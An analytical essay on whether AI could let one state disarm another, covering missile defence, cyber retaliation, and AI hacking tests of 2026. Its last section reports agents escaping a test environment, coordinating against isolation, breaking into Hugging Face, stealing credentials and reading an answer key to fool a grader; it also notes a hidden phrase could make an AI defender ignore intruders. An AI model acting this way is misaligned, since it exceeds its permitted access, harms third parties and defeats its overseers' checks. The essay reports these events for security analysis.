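An attacker with good enough missile defences could miss a few weapons and still stop the retaliation. The United States has only 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. Four fired at one warhead would stop it 96 per cent of the time if their failures were independent. The whole stock could engage 11 warheads this way, and would stop all of them 63 per cent of the time. A single Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles with several warheads each, so one that escaped could launch more than 60 warheads.

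Decoys make missile defence harder. In space, a light balloon can travel alongside a warhead and be hard to tell apart from it, and it costs far less than an interceptor. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need good data on rivals' decoys, and Winter-Levy notes that rivals could manipulate their missile tests to mislead it. He says the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

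Pimpale would put interceptors in orbit, where they could strike a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released any decoys. Because satellites circle the Earth, most would be in the wrong place at any moment. According to a forum essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to be reasonably sure of stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Pimpale envisages about 100,000. By the essay's figure, these could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer of a modern type that burned faster. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike, but it would not stop an intact force of several hundred.

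A state could also retaliate without missiles. Fearon suggests that if defences improved greatly, nuclear states might smuggle small bombs into a rival's territory, the way traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia's Poseidon is such a drone. These weapons would be hard to destroy in a first strike, but a government that found a bomb hidden in its capital would have good reason to think it was meant for a surprise attack.

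### Would AI make it cheap enough?

Pimpale's case depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of countering an added weapon with the cost of adding it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so a rival can always overwhelm the defences by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would win.

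This example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. Pimpale's main forecast is that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Decoys would also raise the cost of defense. If each missile released nine decoys that the interceptors couldn't distinguish from its one warhead, firing two interceptors at each object would cost $2 million per missile, even at $100,000 per interceptor.

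Pimpale's evidence for large savings comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and producing what they sold the other 31 to 51 per cent. He thinks AI could do most of the work in the first two categories. But even if it did all of it for nothing, production would cost the same, and total spending would fall only by a factor of two or three.

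He can reasonably reply that engineering also makes up much of the price of the parts these companies buy. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Suppose AI eliminates every cost of research and administration, including test facilities. Suppose also that half of production spending goes on parts whose prices fall by the same proportion as the cost of the finished product, and that AI halves the other half. Total costs would then fall about sixfold if production was 51 per cent of spending, and elevenfold if it was 31 per cent. A tenfold cut is therefore possible, but only if research and administration no longer cost anything.

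A more serious problem is that these companies build few rockets, so research makes up an unusually large share of their spending. Pimpale's plan requires tens of thousands of interceptors. Suppose an interceptor costs $20 billion to develop and $1 million per unit to build. If a country builds 1,000, each costs $21 million including development, and free research would save 95 per cent. If it builds 100,000, each costs $1.2 million, and free research would save 17 per cent. AI might still design an interceptor that was cheaper to build, but the two companies' accounts are not evidence of how much cheaper.

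Pimpale acknowledges that research can't speed up indefinitely, because people still have to run physical experiments. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would take two to five years to build what it needed, which gives its rival time to respond.

### What the other side could do

Fearon thinks a rival would have many ways to respond, even without advanced AI of its own. It could build more decoys, hide weapons on the seabed, or move its forces along random routes, which no intelligence could predict. He mentions a suggestion that countries worried about transparent oceans could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines could not reach them. He also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be a problem that no computer could solve. Winter-Levy is not sure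 he would make so strong a claim.

Some of these responses would preserve the ability to retaliate but make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which could cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences would be useless against this threat, but the threat would also endanger the state making it and every neutral country.

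Fearon makes a strong case that AI would not give an attacker high confidence of success, but this is less reassuring in a crisis, when a frightened government may strike without high confidence. He accepts this, and considers mutual fear in an intense crisis a more likely danger than a planned attack. His argument also cannot rule out abilities that no one has yet imagined. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies to such arguments that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy would offer protection.

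### A large lead compared with equal AI

Pimpale's argument requires one side to be ahead. If AI made both sides' weapons ten times cheaper, the missile would cost $100,000 and the interceptor $1 million, so the interceptor would still cost ten times as much. Equally capable AI might still change the ratio somewhat, because engineering makes up more of the cost of some weapons than others. If engineering made up 80 per cent of the interceptor's cost and 40 per cent of the missile's, and AI cut those engineering costs by nine-tenths on both sides, the ratio would fall to about 4.4 to one. This would help the defender, but missiles would still be much cheaper than interceptors.

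Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI, much less time than his plan would take. He thinks the gap could grow as better AI speeds up AI research and laboratories guard their secrets more closely. Rendall and colleagues note the opposing view that spies could make any lead short-lived.

The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is less optimistic about states without strong AI. It argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time, which is valuable only if the state can use it to build better defences with its own AI. According to the essay, the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry. Russia's much larger arsenal would protect it for a while, but its economy would become obsolete and its government might eventually collapse, as the Soviet Union did. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to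 disarm.

The claim about small arsenals is convincing, since they have fewer weapons to find and fewer missiles to intercept. The claim about economic decline is less convincing. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times larger than North Korea's, yet have little ability to force it to do anything it strongly opposes. Russia also has access to AI, because it can download open-weight models that are currently only months behind the best. It would have far less computing power to run them, so they might give it good decoy designs but not the industry to match a rival's satellites.

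Even rivals with the same AI would not be equally safe. If both could find any given submarine with probability 0.6, a state with ten submarines at sea would lose all of them about 0.6 per cent of the time, while a state with one, as Britain often has, would lose it 60 per cent of the time.

### Temporary windows

Even between equal rivals, one could also become vulnerable for a while if the other fielded a new sensor first. Winter-Levy says such windows of vulnerability open when an advantage arrives faster than the other side can adapt. American tracking of Soviet submarines created one that lasted for years, but it didn't allow a disarming strike, partly because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

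Having several types of force can therefore make windows of vulnerability much less dangerous. Suppose a breakthrough exposes each type once every ten years and a countermeasure takes two years. A state with only submarines would be exposed a fifth of the time. If the breakthroughs are independent, a state with three types would have all of them exposed at once 0.8 per cent of the time.

If both states had the same AI, these windows could become more common. Suppose AI brought a breakthrough against each type of force every two years but cut the time needed for countermeasures only to one year, because shipyards and tunnelling crews can't speed up as much as software. Each type would then be exposed half the time, and all three at once an eighth of the time if the breakthroughs were independent. Breakthroughs might come less often than this, because new satellites and drones also take time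 to build. But software that reads existing data could improve overnight, and Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not know about it.

If one state has a sensor that can find its rival's submarines, and the rival obtains the same sensor, both states would be vulnerable, because the sensor would let each find the other's submarines without hiding its own. A state can restore its security only by making its forces harder to find or destroy.

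Governments may also react to a disarming capability that doesn't exist. Pimpale expects that the prospect of one would lead states to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning before anyone had finished developing it. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to act in a crisis.

Pimpale thinks a treaty could in principle limit satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but that a leading country would have no reason to sign one that helped only its rival. Equally capable rivals would have more reason to agree, since each would fear the sensors the other might build next. Inspectors could count satellites and interceptors but would struggle to detect software that made better use of data a state already had.

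## Can the ability to retaliate with AI survive a first strike?

People who expect equally capable AI to keep the peace usually have in mind retaliation with AI-enabled cyberattacks. To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker usually has to find and destroy weapons. Retaliation with cyberattacks would depend partly on things that no attacker could destroy, and partly on things that an attacker could make useless without attacking the victim.

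### The parts of a digital force

To retaliate, a victim that still had its model would also need computers to run it, access to the attacker's networks, and flaws in the attacker's software that the software's makers don't know about. It would need electricity, a connection to the outside world, and people to choose targets and give orders. Losing any of these would stop or delay the retaliation.

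| Part | What a first strike could do | How the victim could replace it | Likely to survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very little if copies exist elsewhere, and nothing if the weights are public | Copy the file again | Yes |
| Computing hardware | Destroy large data centres | Buy or build chips, over months or years | Some of it |
| Unpublished software flaws | Patch them in the attacker's own systems | Search for new ones | Only in part |
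| Access to rival networks | Disconnect or rebuild the attacker's own networks | Break in again, in days for ordinary networks and much longer for isolated ones | Often not |
| Operators | Kill them or cut them off at known bases | Train new ones, or leave more to AI agents | Yes, if dispersed |
| Power and connectivity | Cut the grid, cables and satellite links | Use generators or work from another country | Some of it |

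Model weights are the part of an AI capability most likely to survive a first strike. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. If a state keeps copies at 20 sites, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9 per cent. The state can then make more copies from the survivor, which it could not do with a surviving missile. However, a laboratory that guards its weights against theft will keep fewer copies, which makes them easier to destroy. A state that only rents a model over the internet has no copy, and the company that runs the model could cut off access on the first day of a crisis.

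Hardware is harder to protect, and rivals may want to sabotage data centres anyway to slow a state's progress in AI. But a single cabinet of chips can run a very large model, so a state that lost its data centres could probably still run a few copies. Suppose one server has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of finding a usable flaw in a particular target. On average, a state with 10,000 servers would find a flaw in about two and a half hours, one with 1,000 in a day, and one with 100 in ten days. Losing 99 per cent of its 10,000 servers would therefore delay a state's retaliation but not prevent it, though ten days could be too long in a short war.

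### Is it possible to disarm hackers?

In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), a RAND study for the US Air Force, Martin Libicki argues that a state can hardly disarm a cyber opponent with cyberattacks. Hackers need talent, intelligence about the target, flaws to exploit, an ordinary computer and any network connection. They may want powerful machines for breaking codes or analysing software, but they can keep these offline, where they would be hard to reach with a cyberattack. Destroying a hacker's computer would cost its owner a few hundred dollars.

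Libicki concluded that a state's ability to launch cyberattacks is more likely to wear out through use than to be damaged by an enemy attack. Pre-emption is therefore "not a rational motive" for a cyberattack, and the victim has no reason to hurry its reply. If the same were true of nuclear weapons, the reciprocal fear of surprise attack would mostly disappear.

His argument is strongest for small teams of human hackers. A state that planned to retaliate with thousands of AI agents would need large data centres, so it would have more to lose in a first strike. It could still fall back on people with laptops, but they would do less damage.

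Austin Long (2017) was less optimistic in *A cyber SIOP?*, named after the American nuclear war plan, because cyber operators worked at so few bases. In 2014 the US Air Force planned to contribute 39 teams to the country's cyber force, 19 of which might attack other countries' networks. It assigned all 39 to five bases, two of them near San Antonio, Texas. A handful of nuclear strikes, or perhaps a strong conventional attack, could have disabled all the teams, whereas destroying the Air Force's 450 missiles in silos would have taken hundreds of warheads.

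All but two of the teams that might attack other networks were to work from the continental United States, including some that might support commanders in Europe. An enemy could also cut these teams off from the commanders in Europe by severing undersea cables and jamming satellites. Long thought this might tempt one or both sides to strike first in a crisis, but he added that commanders in the United States could still direct the teams over domestic cables, which are harder to reach.

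The two analyses are compatible, since Libicki accepts that a physical attack might work if a state's hackers cluster in one place, and Long describes a force that is clustered this way. An attacker willing to fire missiles at Texas could destroy much of America's cyber force, but would then risk far worse than cyber retaliation. Operators are in more danger if their side has no powerful military to protect them. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, mention an Israeli airstrike in 2019 on cyber operatives working for Hamas.

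### A digital force and Wohlstetter's hurdles

The six hurdles Wohlstetter identified for bombers and missiles also apply to cyber forces. The first is to keep the force working through years of peace. A missile can wait in its silo, but hackers have to keep renewing their tools and their access to rival networks. Borghard and Lonergan quote General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, who said in 2019 that its capabilities "rarely last 6 months". Others can also steal these tools. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools it said it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. A year later the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used one of them.

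The model weights and dispersed operators should clear the second hurdle, surviving the attack. The third, deciding to retaliate and passing on the order, is harder. A British submarine cut off from its commanders can still fire, but a hacking team that loses its connection can't retaliate, because it needs that connection to reach both its commanders and its target.

For a digital force, the fourth hurdle, reaching enemy territory, means having access to the enemy's networks. Long thinks a state could sometimes break into systems with commercial connections within days, but often couldn't reach well-protected military systems in time unless it had entered them before the crisis. In 2011 American officials considered a cyberattack on Libya's air defences but rejected it, partly because it would have taken too long to prepare.

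The fifth hurdle for the victim is getting past the attacker's defences, and the attacker has the advantage of knowing when the war will start. The night before, it can install patches, reset passwords and disconnect its most important networks, which could remove much of the victim's ability to retaliate. But these preparations might warn the victim if it noticed a rival's ministries and power companies going offline together.

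Finally, the retaliation must do the intended damage. Libicki reports that the same attack can have very different results even when repeated on a test range, because a computer is never in exactly the same state twice. The real target will also have changed since the planners studied it.

Suppose the victim of a first strike could retaliate against either a bank or an isolated military radar network. In both cases, its force has a 95 per cent chance of surviving and an 80 per cent chance of receiving its orders. For the bank, the chances of getting in, getting past the defences and doing the intended damage are 70, 70 and 60 per cent. For the radar network, they are 10, 50 and 40 per cent. The overall chance of success is about 22 per cent against the bank and 1.5 per cent against the radar network.

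A digital second strike is therefore much more likely to work against a country's economy than against its armed forces. Schelling would have found this reassuring, since he wanted weapons that could hurt an aggressor but could not disarm anyone. But digital deterrence then depends on whether the economic damage would be severe enough.

### Weapons that expire

Even if nobody can destroy a state's hackers, the state may still feel pressure to use its access to a rival's networks, and the flaws it has found in them, because it can lose both at any time. Libicki wrote that nobody can keep an unused "bag of tricks" for very long. The pressure is greatest when a crisis begins and the rival starts searching its own networks.

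Borghard and Lonergan point out that exploiting a flaw tends to destroy it, and that the attacker may also lose a source of intelligence. This problem, which they call "use it and lose it", gives a state a reason to wait.

Whether a state should use its access first or wait depends on how much the access is worth. Suppose using it at the start of a war would give the state an advantage worth 10. If the state waits for the rival to attack, there is an even chance that the rival will have closed off the access, so waiting loses the state 5 on average if war comes. If it acts when there would otherwise have been no war, it loses 30 from the conflict it provokes and 4 in intelligence. It should then act first only if it thinks the chance of war is above 34/39, or about 87 per cent. If the access were worth 100, because it might decide the war, the threshold would fall to 34/84, or about 40 per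 cent.

The danger comes from access to systems that a rival's army can't fight without, so a flaw in its payroll system is unlikely to start a war.

### The more capable force may be easier to cripple

In *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions* (2019), Jacquelyn Schneider argues that dependence on a new technology can create "pockets of dangerous instability" if rivals can exploit its weaknesses. Her earlier report for the Center for a New American Security, *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), sets out the argument at greater length. Digital networks let armed forces find targets, share information and strike more accurately, but an enemy can attack the networks, and a force that depends on them may not be able to fight without them.

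Her example is the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. Its makers claim that the version with an analogue radar has a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target, and that the digital upgrade raises this to between 72 and 99 per cent. But an enemy can hack the upgraded radar, and crews who rely on its displays may forget how to notice false information and override it. Syria's air defences did not respond when Israeli aircraft flew into the country in 2007, and later reports suggested that Israel may have shut them down with a cyberattack.

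Suppose state A's forces have a strength of 100 with their networks and 40 without, while state B's have 60 with and 55 without. If neither side attacks the other's networks, A wins easily. If B cripples A's networks first, B wins, so B has reason to strike early. A can see this, so it has reason to destroy B's cyber units before they act. The stronger side may therefore strike first even though it would win a war in which both kept their networks.

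Equal strength would not by itself remove the incentive to strike first. If both sides had a strength of 100 with networks and 40 without, each could gain a large advantage by striking first. If those figures were 80 and 70, they would have much less reason to do so. CNAS therefore rates forces that use networks but can fight without them as the most stable. These forces give up some capability, which few governments like to do.

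The paradox probably overstates how readily governments would act on such fears. Players in Schneider's later war games, for instance, did not rush to attack when they felt vulnerable. The 2016 report also assumed that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, which scholars still dispute. Still, armed forces that rely on AI for planning, intelligence and targeting would have more to lose from an attack on their data centres and networks, unless their staff could do the work themselves.

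### What faster AI would change

Andrew Lohn (2025) concludes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that there is no general answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions about what makes cyber conflict distinctive. He then considered how advances in AI might affect each and listed 44 likely effects, though he calls these assessments preliminary. The economic evidence is also weak, since published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of up to a million.

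Two of the 48 propositions directly concern second strikes. One is that states can rapidly regenerate their cyber capabilities, which would make digital retaliation hard to prevent. The other, which is compatible with the first, is that states are likely to use cyber capabilities as first-strike weapons.

AI might speed up regeneration without changing how many usable flaws a state holds. That total is roughly the number it finds each month multiplied by how many months each one lasts. If a state finds 10 a month and each lasts six months on average, it holds about 60. Suppose AI makes both discovery and patching ten times faster. The state then finds 100 a month, each lasting about 18 days, so it still holds about 60.

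If a rival patched every software flaw in a state's stock just before attacking, the state would need about four months to rebuild half the stock without faster AI, but less than two weeks with it. Both figures assume that flaws expire at random and that new software keeps supplying more. Faster AI would therefore make the stock easier to recover, but each flaw would be useful for a much shorter time, which increases the pressure to use a particularly valuable one.

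Access to target systems would recover more slowly, because AI can't speed up every way of getting in. Borghard and Lonergan note that the only way into a closed system may be to tamper with equipment before delivery or to send in a person. An AI agent may write the software for such an operation in an afternoon, but a person still has to physically deliver it.

AI could also let an attacker hit many targets at once. Suppose 100 networks share a flaw, and all of them patch it two days after the first break-in. One team that breaks into a network each day would reach only two or three of them, whereas 100 AI agents working simultaneously could reach them all. Simultaneous attack would help the first striker more than the victim, because the first striker could prepare while its rival's networks were still working normally. The victim would have to coordinate its own agents over damaged networks,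 against an enemy that had just tightened its defences.

### When every defender uses the same model

If one model is clearly the best at protecting networks, most defenders will want to use it, and they will then share its weaknesses. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers, and Borghard and Lonergan report that almost all were running Windows 7. Up-to-date systems were unaffected. Defensive software can itself be the shared weakness. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without any attack.

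An AI defender's weakness might be a phrase hidden in a file that makes the model ignore an intruder. An attacker that found it could use it against every network the model protected. If the weights were public, the attacker could also search for it on its own computers for months without anyone noticing. The difficulty of practising on a secret network protects nuclear command systems, but it would not protect this part of the defence.

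Protecting cyber units with several AI models instead of one reduces the risk of losing them all but raises the risk of losing some. Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of fooling any given model. A state that protects all its cyber units with one model has a 30 per cent chance of losing them all. If it divides them equally among three models with unrelated weaknesses, that chance falls to 2.7 per cent, while the chance of losing at least a third rises to 66 per cent. A company might reasonably prefer the single model, but a state that wants to be sure it can retaliate should prefer three, even if two of them are somewhat worse. If the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of fooling each of those two, the chance of losing all the units would still be only 7.5 per cent.

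Models trained in similar ways on similar data may share weaknesses, so three models could provide less protection than these figures suggest.

### Would digital retaliation hurt enough?

A digital force that survives an attack deters only if the attacker expects retaliation to be painful. According to Libicki, painful retaliation requires the victim to notice the attack, identify the attacker with enough confidence to act, judge the attack serious enough, decide to strike back, and cause real pain. If the attacker put the chances of these five steps at 90, 70, 80, 60 and 40 per cent, it would expect only a 12 per cent chance of being hurt.

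Retaliation can make attribution less certain. Suppose a victim is 80 per cent sure it has identified the right state and retaliates. If it is right, there is an even chance that the attacks will continue anyway. If it is wrong, they will certainly continue, because the real attacker has not suffered. If the attacks continue, the victim should be only 67 per cent sure, and if they continue after a second retaliation, only 50 per cent. Libicki points out that a guilty state can exploit this by carrying on as if it had nothing to do with the original attack. In an open war this problem mostly disappears because both sides already know who they are fighting.

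Cyberattacks have so far done little damage by military standards. Borghard and Lonergan cite the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies, which cut off 225,000 customers for several hours. NotPetya, malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017, cost about $10 billion. As an example of a longer blackout, they use Hurricane Sandy, which left 8.5 million people in the United States without power in 2012, some for weeks. About 50 people died because of the extended power cuts. When Borghard and Lonergan wrote, nobody had reportedly died as a direct result of a cyberattack. That may have changed, because a London hospital trust said in 2025 that delays caused by a ransomware attack had contributed to a patient's death.

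Victims also recover. Libicki argued in 2009 that a complete shutdown of American computer networks would temporarily return the economy to about 1960, and that losing only the publicly accessible ones would temporarily return it to about 1995. The point was fair then but is less reassuring now, because many businesses no longer have the paper records, spare staff or habits that let them work without networks in 1995. An economy that had handed much of its work to AI would have even fewer of these.

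Borghard and Lonergan argue that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation. A state may lack the right access when it wants to respond, or may prefer to keep its access for spying. The effects of a cyberattack would also be uncertain and often small, and are unlikely to do enough damage to provoke a response with bombs. They cite a survey of incidents between 2000 and 2014, which found that rivals usually responded at about the same low level. A 2019 paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly concluded that cyber operations had neither escalated nor been particularly effective at achieving decisive results.

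These findings are encouraging for crisis stability but weaken the case for digital deterrence. If cyberattacks do too little harm to provoke a war, the threat of a cyberattack will probably do little to prevent one, though it may still deter a cyberattack of similar size.

The historical record is inconclusive, though, because states may have held back their most damaging attacks. Borghard and Lonergan accept that escalation becomes more likely when the stakes are high. They consider it especially dangerous when a government badly wants to escalate but lacks a suitable cyber option, because it may turn to conventional weapons. An attacker that removed a rival's ability to retaliate digitally could therefore provoke a missile attack.

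AI might also make retaliation more painful by shortening the gaps between attacks. Borghard and Lonergan expect pauses between rounds of cyberattacks while each side looks for new flaws and access, which they think would give leaders time to calm down and negotiate. If AI cut the search from months to days, the victim could hit the same banks or power companies again before they had fully recovered. The threat of retaliation would then be a better deterrent, but leaders would have less time to end the exchange.

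### Protecting a digital second strike

Keeping copies of the model offline is the cheapest protection. The copies need to include the tools and instructions that make the model useful, and they need regular testing because an untested backup may not run. Spreading servers across many small sites with their own generators costs more, since large data centres are more efficient. A state could reduce this cost by dispersing only the hardware it needs for retaliation and leaving everyday work in the large centres.

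Libicki suggests ways for a state to keep its access to a rival's systems, and the flaws it could exploit in them, usable. He uses "second-strike capability" unusually, to mean the ability to attack again after one's own first attack, but some of his suggestions would also help a victim prepare to retaliate. A state could hide code in a rival's equipment years ahead, so that removing it would require a painstaking search. It could also avoid using widespread flaws, since repairing one protects many systems, and first use the flaws that will soon become obsolete anyway.

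Hiding code this way can backfire, because a rival that found it might fear a first strike, as it might after finding spyware in its command network. Keeping weights and servers on a state's own territory doesn't carry this risk. A force that relied more on them and rebuilt its access after an attack would retaliate more slowly but alarm its rivals less.

The other main protection is practising how to work without computers. After the 2015 attack, Ukrainian engineers restored power by visiting substations and closing the switches by hand. That same year, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, partly because an enemy might interfere with satellite navigation.

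The stability of a crisis depends partly on whether armed forces or civilian services practise coping with cyberattacks. In the earlier example, a state whose rival's force was only 20 per cent survivable would strike first if it thought the chance of attack was above 20 per cent. If both armed forces learned to fight without their networks, halving both the gain from striking first and the loss from being struck first, that threshold would rise to 43 per cent. If both countries also prepared their hospitals, banks and power companies well enough to halve the damage from retaliation, the threshold would fall back to 20 per cent, because leaders would have less to fear from digital retaliation. Even so, no government should leave its hospitals exposed so that its rival can deter it, and these preparations would reduce the harm a cyber war did to both countries.

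## What do the AI cyber tests and incidents of 2026 show?

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first AI to take over a simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built as a test. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. By December, two OpenAI models were taking over a much better protected network in every attempt they finished. Between April and December, about 700 of OpenAI's agents also attacked a real company without anyone telling them to.

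These events are strong evidence that AI can break into networks. Disarming a rival is harder, because the attacker must get into every network the victim could use to retaliate, stay hidden until it is ready to strike, and then disable them all at once.

### AISI's simulated networks

Mythos Preview completed the April network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* adds that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement. Better evidence is that the newer version also completed Cooling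 Tower, a network focused on industrial control systems, which no model had completed before.

Neither network had active defenders, and the models started with access already gained.

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy. It has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

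| Reported | Network | Model | Successful attempts | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None active |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | None active |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None active |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | None active |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automatic protection, no responders |
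| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | Automatic protection, no responders |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automatic protection, no responders |

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run real network. AISI had protective software running but no person or AI to respond to an intrusion. It also turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and left out recent security updates. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router setup mistake let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

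Other features of the test probably make the models look less capable than they are. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But he warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports both remarks.

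### How far the tests are from a disarming attack

The lack of responders matters most for disarmament, because a state's command networks would have them. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. If responders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour, GPT-6 Astra would go unnoticed throughout a run of median length about 11 per cent of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 45 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at just over five hours, would go unnoticed 76 per cent of the time. Newer models could therefore become much more dangerous to a defended network by getting faster, even if they found no more flaws.

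Twelve successes in 12 attempts also don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. A model that succeeded only 78 per cent of the time would still manage 12 in a row about one time in 20. Its chance of taking over ten similar networks, each at the first attempt, would be about 8 per cent. With a 95 per cent success rate, that chance would be 60 per cent. An attacker can retry cheaply in a simulation, where a median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, but a real defender that noticed the first attempt would make the second harder.

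The attacker would then have to wait. If it has entered ten networks and the defender has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering each intrusion, the chance that all ten remain hidden is 35 per cent after one month and 4 per cent after three. The models in AISI's tests did not have to wait, because each run ended when the model reached its goal.

Results on real products are less dramatic than those on simulated networks. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on actual software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A state's most sensitive systems are probably more like the challenges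 Astra failed than like a company network, though some of those systems run on old equipment with known weaknesses.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

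It is hard to say by how much, because AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours and the newest models almost always complete it, even with a tight limit on computation. If the length of task that models can complete had reached 12 hours and kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, in a little over two years. But a long operation against a rival takes more than the ability to complete long tasks, because AI can't speed up every way of getting in.

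### Seven hundred agents attack a company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased research model, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to the research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

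METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

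Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and were looking for a way to fool the marking program. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they also read the answer key.

The attackers took information and did little damage. Hugging Face found that they had accessed some internal datasets and stolen several credentials, but found no sign that they had altered its public models or the software it distributes. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The attack therefore doesn't show whether agents could have shut the company down, though with the access they had, they could presumably have done far more harm if they had tried to.

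The coordination is more relevant to disarming a rival, because an attacker would need it to disable many networks at once. The agents shared what they found and divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the others. METR found that together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. OpenAI concluded that defenders should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

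OpenAI described Hugging Face's systems as hardened, but DeepLearning.AI reported that the agents used ordinary misconfigurations. Because Hugging Face's business is letting strangers upload files, it is also far more exposed than a military command network. The agents had days to explore its systems and did not have to strike at a particular moment.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible or what model the attacker had used. On 19 July, alerts about separate activity on OpenAI's own systems led its staff to investigate. The next day, a week after the attack had ended, they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack.

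Hugging Face therefore identified its attacker with the help of a phone call from the attacker, which a hostile government would not have made. Intelligence agencies have sources that Hugging Face lacks, but a state would need more certainty to retaliate than a company needs to replace its passwords.

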